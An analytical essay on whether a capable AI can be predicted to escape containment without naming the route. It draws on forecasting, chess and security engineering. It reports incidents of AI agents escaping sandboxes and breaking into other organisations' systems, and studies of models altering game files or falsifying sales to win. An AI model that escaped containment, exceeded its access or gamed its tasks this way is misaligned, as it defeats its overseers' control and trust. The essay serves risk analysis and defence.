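# Can One Predict That a Capable System Will Defeat Containment Without Naming the Route?

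## What the prediction says and what would count as a failure

Some people who study AI risk predict that a sufficiently capable AI system will escape whatever confines it, but say they do not know how. Critics reply that a prediction without a mechanism is not worth much.

The disagreement is about containment, the technical measures used to keep a program, or whoever controls it, from affecting or informing anything outside a set boundary. A route is the particular sequence of flaws, channels or human errors by which containment fails. Critics want a concrete causal story, a step-by-step account of how the predicted failure would happen. The forecaster makes only an aggregate prediction, claiming that some failure in a class will occur, or how often such failures will occur, without specifying which. Aggregate predictions are ordinary. An insurer expects a certain number of house fires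 next year without knowing which houses will burn, and defenders of the AI prediction often cite chess, where a spectator can expect the stronger player to win without foreseeing the moves. But the insurer knows what counts as a house fire, while "it will get out" is far less definite, so much of judging the AI prediction consists of finding out what the forecaster means.

### The barriers

A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. A company that rents out computing power can run many customers' VMs on one server, with each customer seeing what looks like a private computer. The hypervisor is the software that runs the VMs and keeps them apart. The *hypervisor* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes it as the component that manages the guest operating systems and controls the flow of instructions between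 them and the hardware. A familiar example is VirtualBox, which lets a Windows user run Linux in a window. In a VM escape, a program inside a VM gains control of the machine that hosts it. On a rented server, this would endanger every other customer too, which is why *From Hypervisor to Container* (Baviskar, R and Nath, 2026), a survey of cloud security research, ranks VM escape as the most severe threat to shared machines.

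"Sandbox" is a broader term for any restricted environment in which people run untrusted software. NIST's *Sandbox* entry gives the example of a Java applet, a small program that a web page could run in the visitor's browser, usually without access to the visitor's files or network. A virtual machine can serve as a sandbox, and so can a container, a lighter setup in which the program shares the host's operating system.

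An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer and the outside. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, gives the example of two computers on opposite sides of a room and a person who carries a disk from one to the other. Data can therefore cross an air gap by hand when a person decides to move it.

A side channel is a way for a computer to leak information unintentionally through its physical behaviour, such as timing or power use. Similarly, anyone who can read a house's electricity meter can tell when the family is on holiday. In the usual computing example, two customers on one server share a processor's cache, its small store of recently used data, and one may be able to spy on the other. A side channel becomes a covert channel when a program deliberately uses it to send information past a boundary.

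A zero-day is a flaw that somebody uses before the people who could fix it know about it. If a spy agency reads messages through a flaw in a phone app before the app's maker learns of it, the agency has used a zero-day.

### Four claims that people run together

Somebody who predicts an escape may be asserting any of the following:

1. The barrier has a flaw.
2. Someone able enough could find it.
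3. This system will find it and use it.
4. This system will do so within a given time.

Each claim includes the one before it and adds something, so each is at most as probable as the one before. There is plenty of evidence that flaws exist. Baviskar and his co-authors report that a single automated testing tool found 35 previously unknown flaws in two widely used hypervisors. After a few results like that, nobody should assume that a large piece of software is free of flaws. But the number of flaws found barely changes the forecast about a particular system in a particular year.

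Suppose, for illustration, that the chance that the barrier has a flaw is 0.99, the chance that an able attacker could find it is 0.9, the chance that this system ever finds and uses it is 0.5, and the chance that it does so this year is 0.2, with each figure assuming the ones before it. The product is about 0.089. If new research made the flaw a certainty, the product would rise only to 0.090. Any remaining disagreement would be about the other three factors, and a list of past flaws, however long, is only indirect evidence about those.

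In 2017 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a study of more than 200 zero-day flaws. On average, 6.9 years passed between a flaw's first private discovery and its public disclosure (SiliconANGLE, 2017). A quarter of the flaws lasted less than 1.51 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5. So a forecaster could have been right that a program had a serious flaw that a skilled person could find (one already had), and still have been wrong by a decade about when it would become public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the dataset, which covers 2002 to 2016, is small and possibly idiosyncratic. An AI system that searches faster than people did then would shorten these intervals, and much of the dispute between the two sides is about by how much.

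People who certify security products already keep these claims apart. Under *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, evaluators score the work of finding and demonstrating an attack separately from the work of repeating it on another card. For both, they consider elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it and equipment. The guidance also illustrates how much the time limit matters. An attack that takes a week is useless if the card holds only its owner's keys and the issuer cancels them within days of a reported loss, but an attack that takes a year may still be worthwhile if the card holds keys that the whole system shares.

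None of this refutes the forecaster, who can fairly reply that greater capability pushes the second and third factors in the product towards one, and that a long enough window does the same for the last. That is probably the best reading of "a sufficiently capable system will get out". It makes the prediction mainly a claim about capability and time, so the forecaster has to say how capable the system must be and by when it will get out, but not how.

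The forecaster should also say whether "this system" means one system in one containment setup or any system anywhere, and how many opportunities for failure the prediction covers. Without that number, a count of failures gives no rate. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs in 2026 and found three incidents in which its model Claude had reached the open internet and entered other organisations' systems. That is one incident in about 47,000 runs. A forecast that such an incident would occur somewhere in the whole set would have been correct, though the same forecast about any single run would very probably have been wrong.

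### What makes a prediction without a route testable

When Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, looked for long-range forecasts to score, it found that vaguely phrased ones can be hard or impossible to judge afterwards. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" One reader might count the company's announcement as expansion, another its permission to test cars there, and a third the first paid ride, and these events may be months apart. A prediction that a capable system will "get out" is at least as ambiguous.

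The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran a large forecasting tournament for the US intelligence community, says that a forecasting question should pass the "clairvoyance test". People must be able to settle the question within a set time and with no room for debate about who was right (Tetlock, 2015, *Edge Master Class 2015*). To pass this test, a prediction about containment must specify the barrier, the level of capability and effort, the time window and what counts as failure, but it need not name the route.

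Burglar-resistant safes show that this is workable. In the test for the TL-15 rating, as the safe dealer Safe and Vault Store describes it, engineers attack the door with specified tools for fifteen minutes of working time. The safe passes if they can neither open the door nor make a hole of six square inches. The TL-30 rating allows thirty minutes and more cutting tools, and higher classes in UL's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* add torches and explosives. Someone can bet that a TL-15 safe will fail against explosives without saying where the hole will be.

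Of the four conditions, capability is the hardest to pin down for an AI system. Shirey's glossary defines "attack potential" by the attacker's expertise, resources and motivation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) addresses expertise and resources by describing five levels of adversary and asking what it would take to protect a given secret against each. *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, introduced a benchmark that tests whether an AI agent can break out of a container. Motivation needs separate treatment because a high score is evidence that a system could get out, but not that it would try without being asked.

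With the four conditions filled in, "it will get out" might become this:

> By 31 December 2027, an AI agent in a virtual machine with no outside network access, on a hypervisor with every published fix installed, will run a command on the host computer that its operators did not authorise. The agent uses the best model on public sale on 1 January 2027 and runs for at most 1,000 hours in total. Any route counts, except a setting the operators left open by mistake. The developer or a government institute must publicly confirm the event. If nobody runs such an agent, the forecast is void.

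The details are arbitrary and a forecaster may change any of them, but specifying them lets the forecaster give a probability that can be scored. Under the Brier score, which Tetlock's tournament used, the penalty is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. A forecaster who gave 30 percent scores 0.49 if the escape happens and 0.09 if it does not. One who gave 90 percent scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not. A single outcome is a very weak test of either forecaster. It takes many such forecasts to find out whether events a forecaster calls 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time.

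Forecasters have been making predictions of this kind for some years. In December 2024, about three weeks before the deadline, 29 forecasters on Metaculus (2024) gave a 5 percent chance that an AI system would be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access to another computer system before 2025. The answer was no. For the same event before 2033, the forecast was 95 percent in June 2025, as shown in a list of related questions on a Metaculus (2023) page about harm from AI agents. Traders on Manifold's play-money copy of the 2033 question put it at 88 percent in April 2025. None of these questions specifies a route. The rise from 5 percent to around 90 is almost entirely due to the longer period covered by the later forecasts.

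A companion question on Metaculus, *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025), asked for a date. In July 2025 its 14 forecasters had a median estimate of July 2028, and the middle half of their estimates ran from January 2027 to May 2030. If the question's rules count the incident of July 2026, in which two OpenAI models broke into another company's systems, the event came before that whole range. In that case the forecasters expected the right kind of event without naming a route, but expected it too late. The sample is small, but because the forecasters gave dates, their error can be measured, which would be impossible if they had only predicted that it would happen "sooner or later".

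A precisely worded question can exclude events that matter. Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* carefully specifies what counts, whose reports count and the deadline (the end of 2045), and it accepts access through stolen credentials, software flaws or misuse of an interface. But it also requires a system in real-world use and excludes laboratory demonstrations, so it might miss an escape from a test environment, which is what many people worry about. Tetlock calls this the tradeoff between rigour and relevance and suggests clusters of small, clear questions around a big one. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* describes the opposite danger, "trivial pathways", in which a forecast comes true in a way that has little to do with what the forecaster had in mind.

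### Degrees of failure

"Getting out" can mean at least three different events: a program leaks information, reaches an outside network, or takes control of the host. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* classifies isolation similarly, by the tools a model may use, the protection of the host, and access to the network.

These cannot be ranked on a single scale with control of the host at the top, because one can happen without another. A program that takes over an air-gapped host is still cut off from outside networks, while a program can reach the internet without breaking out of its virtual machine if somebody gave that machine a connection. Information can also cross a boundary when the network looks closed. For example, AISI cut an agent off from outside networks, except for the link to the language models that drove it, and the agent still worked out the organisation's name and its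 operator's full name. The information in that test travelled inwards, so strictly speaking containment held, but the result shows that an agent without network access can still obtain information it was not given.

Forecasts can be divided in the same way. After the July 2026 incident, Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July* covered only whether the AI agents had taken any OpenAI model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Fourteen forecasters gave a 7 percent chance that this would be confirmed before 2027, though they all knew that something had got out.

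Defeating a barrier also differs from passing through one that people left open. According to Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, the OpenAI models defeated a barrier that was in place, hacking their way out of an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The Coalition for Secure AI reviewed a group of 2026 incidents and found that in most of them the agent used network access that people had provided, deliberately or through misconfiguration, and did not escape a sandbox. It classifies another case, in which an agent interfered with gym bookings, as a failure of authority because the agent had more power than its user should have given it and broke no boundary.

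Whether an escape through a barrier left open by mistake, such as a misconfigured firewall, should count depends on the purpose of the forecast. For people who have to live with the consequences, it plainly should, since the damage is the same and human error is part of any real system. But it is little evidence that capable systems defeat barriers, because a much less capable program could have escaped the same way. The definition of failure should also specify how much human help is allowed. Christopher Whyte, a security scholar at VCU, said in an interview with the university that the significance of the July incident depended on whether the model had really hacked a company on its own.

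Finally, "I do not know how" is a different answer from "I will not say how". Federal Times reported that 40 percent of the flaws in the RAND study were still unknown to the public when it appeared. Somebody knew about these flaws, which were the sort that governments might keep secret for spying. A listener cannot tell from silence alone whether a route is withheld or missing, but someone who has a route can prove it without publishing it, for instance by showing it privately to the software's maker. A forecaster without a route must instead argue from a reference class, the set of past cases that supplies a frequency for predicting a new one, or defend the size of a catch-all, the probability reserved for causes that nobody has listed.

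## Why an outcome can be easier to foresee than the moves

A forecaster who names no route needs another reason for confidence, and the usual one comes from chess. In *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, imagines Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. He could only guess that either man would play the move that looked best to Yudkowsky himself, so his guess would be the same for both. He still expects Kasparov to win. A draw or a Kasparov loss would count against that belief, so it is testable even though it does not change his forecast of any single move.

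In his everyday example, he is in an unfamiliar city and a friend drives him to the airport. He cannot predict which way the car will turn at each junction, but he can predict, even before getting in, that it will end up at the airport. To do so, he needs to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a drive and knows the roads.

Applied to containment, the argument has three premises: the system is pursuing a goal that requires getting out, it is skilled enough compared with the people who built the barrier, and some sequence of actions open to it would defeat the barrier. If all three are true, a forecaster can expect an escape without knowing the sequence. The last premise is easy to miss in the airport example because everyone assumes that a road to the airport exists.

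### Unpredictable moves

The novelist Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about a superhuman intelligence, but the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it on the grounds that nobody could write such a story. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, states more generally that a less intelligent player cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in a game too complicated for perfect play. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. A reader of the entry objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its program on paper, which is right in principle. The rule is about what people can predict in the time they have and without a machine, but people who guard a computer system have machines.

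As a program gets stronger, an observer becomes less sure of its next move and more sure of the final result. This state of mind is called "Vingean uncertainty". Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate it with the chess engine Stockfish 17 in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They could not predict the engine's moves against them, but they could easily predict that it would win. They expect the same of AI systems that steer events in the real world.

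Both strong and weak opponents can make unpredictable moves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with a thought experiment. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and a novice, with no idea which is best, gives each a 5 percent chance. "RandomBlue" is a second opponent that picks its moves at random using the novice's own probabilities. The novice's forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but he expects to lose to Deep Blue and may well beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move he thought unlikely, he should suspect that it is better than anything he saw and expect to lose sooner, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. So a forecaster who says only that an AI system "will do things we cannot anticipate" has given no reason to expect an escape, because that would also be true of a system that chose its actions at random.

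Spectators can expect very different results from two opponents with identical move probabilities because no spectator can work out everything that follows from each move. The rules of chess settle those consequences, so someone with unlimited time could work through every possible game and would no longer need to think about skill. For real spectators, the belief that Deep Blue is strong adds information about the ending that their guesses about single moves leave out.

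Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay found the whole phenomenon unremarkable. One, commenting on a 2012 repost, *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence*, pointed out that nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, but anyone can predict that many tosses will come out close to half heads. In 1,000 tosses, the number of heads will fall between 469 and 531 about 95 percent of the time, and no intelligence is involved. That is the insurer's kind of aggregate prediction, and it needs only the probability of each toss. The chess prediction needs knowledge of what the player is trying to do. Another reader compared Kasparov to a thermostat set to 20°C. The owner cannot say when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many guests turn up, but can say what the temperature will be. This seems to me<br>

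the closer comparison, and it also suggests how such predictions fail: a small heater in a large, cold hall will run all night without reaching 20°C.

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) offered a proof that no person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. If someone could, they could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition. The proof concerns precise and consistent prediction, and Yampolskiy grants that statistical forecasts can still do better than chance. A novice can also predict many individual decisions, for instance that Stockfish will usually recapture after losing its queen. Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability means AI can never be completely safe, but the proof does not support this. If Stockfish has only its king left, a novice may be unable to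 predict its moves but can still be certain that it will not win, because a lone king cannot give checkmate.

### The record behind the confidence

The spectator's confidence in the stronger player rests on a great many games. Most chess organisations measure strength with the Elo system, named after its inventor, Arpad Elo. The international chess federation, FIDE, adopted it in 1970, according to Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

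expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a gap of 400 points, the power of ten is 10^(−1), or 0.1, and the expected score is 1/1.1, about 0.91. For 800 points it is 1/1.01, about 0.99. A draw counts as half a point, so a player could average 0.91 while winning only 85 of 100 games, with 12 draws and 3 losses.

Ratings stay tied to results because every rated game can change them. Under the FIDE (2023) regulations, the change is the player's actual score minus the expected score, multiplied by a fixed factor, which is 10 for most of the strongest players. A favourite with an expected score of 0.92 who loses drops about nine points. Players who keep scoring below expectation soon have lower ratings.

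Sonas (2011), in *The Elo rating system*, checked the Elo formula against 1.54 million rated games. In the 836 games with a rating gap of exactly 400 points, the favourites scored 88.2 percent, slightly less than the formula predicts. Over most of the range, favourites scored about what the formula predicts for a gap five-sixths as large. Favourites rated 700 to 900 points higher than their opponents typically scored between 98 and 100 percent.

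Upsets still happen. *The 1858-Rated Kid Who Beat a Super-GM* (Ris, 2026) recounts how a young Thai player rated 1858 beat Andrey Esipenko, one of the world's leading grandmasters, in July 2026. *Greatest Olympiad Underdogs* (Ris, 2026) includes an upset at that year's Olympiad between players almost 600 rating points apart. Such results are compatible with the ratings, since some very unlikely ones will occur among millions of games.

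Nobody has the equivalent of a chess rating for a hypervisor, or for an AI system trying to get past one. Without such a measure, the claim that "a sufficiently capable system will get out" can easily become circular. If "sufficiently capable" just means capable enough to get out, the claim is true by definition and can't be used to predict what any actual system will do. A forecast that Kasparov will beat Mr. G avoids this problem because Kasparov earned his rating against other people before he played Mr. G. A containment forecaster likewise needs a measure of capability that is independent of the escape being predicted.

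### Positions that skill cannot win

In noughts and crosses, a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategy. The game is so small that an ordinary person can play it perfectly too, so extra intelligence doesn't help. Physical laws can have the same effect. Yampolskiy quotes the example of an arbitrarily smart agent that cannot turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. If a barrier limits a system in this way, the forecaster's third premise is false. There are proofs that some boundaries hold under stated assumptions.

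Most barriers probably resemble a different case, in which the weaker side has a large advantage but can lose it through mistakes. Chess offers a way to study this, because a strong player can give a handicap by starting without some pieces. The versions of the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero for handicap play had together played more than a million games by December 2025.

Leela's results when playing without one knight improved quickly. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara beat it by six wins to two, with two draws. That December, Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, won one game, lost six and drew seven. The project's announcement, *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025), credits the improvement to a neural network specialised for handicap games. The same handicap was therefore enough for Navara to win his match against the March version,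 but not enough for Liang to win his against its successor.

Thinking time also made a large difference. In January 2025 Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, lost to Leela by 8.5 to 0.5 with three minutes per player and two extra seconds per move. A day earlier Joel Benjamin, a much lower-rated grandmaster, had finished a match against Leela with an hour per player and thirty extra seconds per move. He won the match with two wins, one loss and five draws. Both results appear in a forum thread, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025).

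Leela can still win after giving up more than a knight. In November 2025 it played 31 slow games without a rook against players in Jerusalem, some of whom held master titles, and won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) estimates that a slow match would be even against an opponent rated about 2400 if Leela starts without a rook, and about 2600 if it starts without a knight. In a 2026 challenge with fast games, Leela played without its queen and its opponents without a knight. It scored over 86 percent in the first 300 games against strong players. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) reports that after the organisers allowed an extra second per move, only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best fast players, had a winning score, 20 to 14. The organiser expected Leela's results to get noticeably worse with each extra minute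 on the clock.

The public statistics probably overstate the engine's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of its online games, suggests that people who start winning stop or choose a harder setting, while people who are losing keep trying. The analysis also recommends the games to anyone who assumes that a structural advantage always beats intelligence. But one commenter, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess in his life, eventually beat Leela when it started without its bishops and knights. He exchanged pieces until it had only a few possible moves, then checked that he was safe against each of them. Several of the winners in Jerusalem also simplified the position. A defender of a computer system can similarly reduce the number of actions available to the confined program.

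The AI researcher Richard Ngo suggests that "bounded" players, who cannot calculate everything, should play solidly when ahead if their opponent may know something they do not. They should also treat an apparently terrible move by a strong opponent as a possible trap. A pointless-looking queen sacrifice is more suspicious when the opponent had good alternatives than when the opponent was losing anyway. Ngo also suggests starting from positions whose value is clear no matter who steered the game there, such as an obvious checkmate in one move, and working outwards. By this reasoning, a defender should trust a simple barrier that people can check more than a complicated one that merely looks strong.

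### Leaving the board

All of these games were played on the board, whereas escaping containment is like making a move off it. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds. The term describes a limit of human imagination and does not imply that the agent can get out of a box. On the board, a chess engine is uncontainable in this sense to a novice, but Yudkowsky adds that the novice knows it "won't suddenly reach out and upset the board." The engines' wins over millions of games are therefore no evidence that they can escape from the game.

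Yudkowsky replies that real games take place in a complicated world. *Real is rich*, another page from the same body of work, lists things a real chess player could do besides making legal moves, from annoying the opponent to bribing the referees. Some strategies might be impossible to recognise even if we saw them in advance. An eleventh-century person shown a drawing of an air conditioner would not know that it could cool a house. This is a good reason to distrust any list of routes that claims to be complete. It is weaker evidence about how likely an escape is, and the page gives only a probability of at least one third that a superintelligence with more than very narrow options is cognitively uncontainable.

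Language models are less confined to legal moves than chess engines are. Malmqvist (2025), in *Winning at All Cost*, described a lost game of noughts and crosses to three models and asked what they would do. The opponent was threatening to complete two lines, and the model could block only one. The description also mentioned that the model could edit the game's files. Across six instructions, o1 chose to alter the game in 17.5 percent of cases, r1 in 27.5 percent and o3-mini in 37.1 percent. When the instruction was to always find a creative way to win, the average rose to 77.3 percent. Without any such instruction, every model made a legal move and accepted the loss. The models only stated what they would do, and the description had practically offered them the option of altering the game.

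*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) reports similar results from a broader test. Models were given eight kinds of task in which an unintended action would earn a high score, such as logging an invalid sale to reach a quota. All the leading models tested did this at least some of the time in most of the settings. In four pairs of models, training in reasoning by reinforcement learning raised the rate by 32 to 170 percent. None of the tasks required a model to defeat a barrier, so the results are evidence about whether a system will break rules but provide little evidence about whether it could escape containment.

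They also make the first premise, that the system is working towards something that requires getting out, harder to settle in general. Stockfish's programmers gave it a goal that everyone knows. A language model's goal depends on its training and instructions, and a few words raised the rate of cheating from zero to more than half. Defenders of the prediction answer that they don't need to know the final goal, because some intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, are useful for almost any goal. That is plausible for a system with large-scale goals in the outside world, but a system that can finish its task inside the barrier has much less reason to leave.

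### Many routes and several layers

Suppose a barrier has 200 possible routes through it, each with an independent 1 percent chance of working. The chance that they all fail is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent, so the chance that at least one works is about 87 percent. A forecaster could then be right to expect an escape and also right to bet against any one route a critic asked about. This is probably the clearest case in which refusing to name a route is reasonable.

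The same kind of arithmetic can favour the defender. Suppose a program must get through three independent layers, each of which fails 10 percent of the time. The chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. Here the defender needs only one layer to hold, whereas with the 200 routes the attacker needed only one to work.

Both calculations depend heavily on independence, which real systems often lack. Three layers may share an administrator's password, and 200 routes may all depend on the same piece of software. The system's own ability is another shared cause. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the system is weak or strong. Each route works 0.1 percent of the time for a weak system and 1.9 percent for a strong one, and each layer fails 1 percent of the time against a weak system and 19 percent against a strong one. The averages are still 1 percent per route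 and 10 percent per layer, but the totals change:

| Assumption | At least one of 200 routes works | All three layers fail |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everything is independent | 87% | 0.1% |
| The system may be weak or strong | 58% | 0.34% |
| All routes, or all layers, succeed or fail together | 1% | 10% |

Shared causes therefore weaken both the forecaster's argument from many routes and the defender's argument from many layers. Anyone who assumes independence in one calculation should also assume it in the other, or explain why the cases differ.

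A real barrier can have several layers and face many attempts. If each of 200 independent attempts has a 0.1 percent chance of getting through all three layers, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18 percent. But repeated attempts on the same barrier are rarely independent, since a barrier that has survived 199 of them is probably stronger than average.

The 1 percent chance per route was invented for the example. If it were 0.01 percent, the chance that any of the 200 independent routes works would fall from 87 percent to about 2 percent. Critics who say the prediction cannot be tested have a point here, because a forecaster who cannot name the routes will also have trouble counting them or estimating how often each one works.

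## The demand for a concrete causal story

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the fullest statement of the complaint that nobody can test such predictions. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, an AI company whose opponents say its work will destroy the world. They want a theory that also predicts something about the weaker systems people can study now, though they say it would be unreasonable to ask for proof that an unfriendly superintelligence already exists. They call a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable".

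Barnett and colleagues also object that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way, and then said in hindsight that their theory had been compatible with this all along. The book's online appendix lists incidents that supposedly show "alien drives" in AI systems, including a model that cheated on coding tasks and a chatbot that turned antisemitic. The critics reply that people cheat and hate too, so a theory of "human drives" fits the list better.

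Probability makes the complaint precise. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a certain barrier cannot hold today's best models. She thinks a year of testing has a 60 percent chance of producing an escape if the barrier cannot hold them and a 20 percent chance if it can. An escape should then raise her probability to 75 percent, and a year without one should lower it to 33 percent. It would be a mistake for her to become more confident whatever the result, and if she would stay at 50 percent regardless, she isn't predicting anything about the test.

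Barnett and colleagues write about motives and extinction and say little about containment. Even if they are right that AI systems have no alien drives, a system might still leave a sandbox simply because doing so would raise its score on a task. Containment is also easier to test on weak systems. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the AI that engineers can still safely correct as one that "can't escape onto the internet". By 2026 agents had reached the open internet from test environments, and their developers could still investigate what had happened. That fits the long middle period that Barnett and colleagues expect, in which AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but not in others. It also means that, at least for containment, people can make predictions about earlier systems.

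Other critics ask for less than a theory. One wants a specific, plausible account of why humanity would lose. This critic says that if scientists brought back Neanderthals and made them smarter and stronger than us, we would still want to know why living alongside them should end in our extinction. Another calls the usual takeover scenarios superficial because they leave out manufacturing, and notes that the F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from initial design to large-scale production. Both objections concern what happens after containment has failed, so neither gives a reason to think that a system will stay in its virtual machine.

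Critics who do apply the demand to containment may have any of four reasons for it, and some are much better than others.

### So that other people can check

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers found with an AI model, one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and one on a cut-down version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. A cryptographer's blog post, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), explains that outsiders can check the HAWK attack much more easily than the AES one. The HAWK attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it works. The AES result is a subtler speed-up. Even with a computer-checked proof, a human expert would still have to confirm that the theorem states what it should.

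A step-by-step story frees listeners from having to trust the speaker only if someone can test the steps. Yudkowsky and Soares devote three chapters to Sable, a fictional AI that slips past its guards and takes over the world, but readers can't test any of the steps in its story. *Beware of non evidence based argumentation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the book for this reason, saying that it offers science fiction instead of evidence. So some critics want a story from forecasters, while others object to being given one. The two complaints are compatible if both groups want steps that someone can check.

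Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes a version of the demand that can be met without a causal story. It argues that people who assign a probability to extinction have no model connecting laboratory findings to the final outcome. During the Covid pandemic, by contrast, people could test models that used hospital admissions data against actual deaths, even though the models didn't specify who would infect whom. The equivalent for containment might be a model that uses an AI system's success rate on a benchmark of sandbox escapes to predict how many escapes will occur in real use. Other people could check that prediction without anyone naming a route. Wanting to check a forecast is therefore a good reason to demand a testable link between it and present evidence, but the link doesn't have to be a causal story.

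### To find out what to fix

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, treats the Sable story as a list of places to put defences. Sable starts thinking in a language that its developers' tools can barely interpret, steals a copy of its own weights, and gets access to biological laboratories. Each step would be harder if developers treated the strange language as a warning and the company and the laboratories improved their security. A defender who is told only that "it will get out somehow" can't identify specific steps like these to block.

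This is a reason to want a mechanism, but not to disbelieve a forecast that lacks one. A doctor who cannot name a patient's illness may still be right that the patient is ill. People can also prepare for failures they cannot list. A smoke alarm works whatever started the fire, and a limit on what an escaped program could reach would help however it got out. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026), a blog post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives similar advice about encryption. Cryptographic agility is the ability to replace one encryption method with another without rebuilding everything around it, so an organisation that has it does not need to know in advance which method will fail.

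General preparation is not enough when a company can pay for only one improvement, because a forecast with no mechanism will not help it choose between a stronger hypervisor and closer supervision of its staff. Defenders can also rely too much on a causal story, closing the route it describes while leaving easier ones open.

### To bring out the assumptions

Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains that Yudkowsky and Soares's case depends on "fast takeoff", the idea that AI will pass very quickly from below human ability to far above it. Collier finds only two sentences about this premise in their book's introduction and no defence of it. Yudkowsky has answered that the argument does not need fast takeoff. Readers can hardly settle that dispute while the argument's steps remain unstated.

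The Sable chapters are more open to criticism because they give more detail. Kraus finds it unrealistic that Sable's developers do no real safety testing, that the world has no meaningful AI regulation, and that intelligence agencies blame human hackers for Sable's attacks. Kraus can raise these objections only because the story includes those details.

Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* raises a similar objection to the comparison with chess. In chess, both players see the whole board and start with equal forces, and a person losing to an engine could run a second copy and play its moves. The article is about power over the physical world, where it expects even a brilliant system to need slow experiments. But its objection also suggests asking whether a confined system can see how the barrier works, whether it can practise, and whether the defenders have an AI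 system of their own. The answers won't all favour the defender. For example, a system can experiment on software much faster than on biology, which helps it unless somebody is watching for failed attempts.

The chance of an escape depends heavily on whether the system can try again after a failure. Take a story with six steps, each of which has an 80 percent chance of working if the earlier ones did. The chance that the whole story comes true is 0.8^6, or about 26 percent. If the system also has a second, independent way of doing each step that is just as likely to work, each step's chance rises to 96 percent and the total to about 78 percent. Critics of long stories tend to do the first calculation, while people who expect an escape tend to assume something closer to the second. Much of their disagreement is about whether a system that fails once gets another try. Forecasters should answer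 that question even if they give no steps.

### So that the argument does not condemn every barrier

Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI system's friendly behaviour is weak evidence of friendly goals, because many different goals could produce it. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The coworker might be generous or might be plotting to poison everyone, and nobody should believe in the plot without specific evidence.

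Similarly, the claim that "there may be a route that nobody has thought of" applies to every containment barrier, including a locked cupboard with a switched-off computer inside. If a forecaster's argument leads to the same prediction for the cupboard as for a web browser's sandbox, it does not depend on the details of either barrier and must be wrong about at least one.

Security research has a more general version of this difficulty. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that people can observe that a system is insecure, by seeing someone break it, but can never observe that it is secure. The claim that any password shorter than eight characters is insecure therefore cannot be refuted, because refuting it would require observing that some short password is secure. But one successful attack would refute a claim that some measure is enough to make a system safe.

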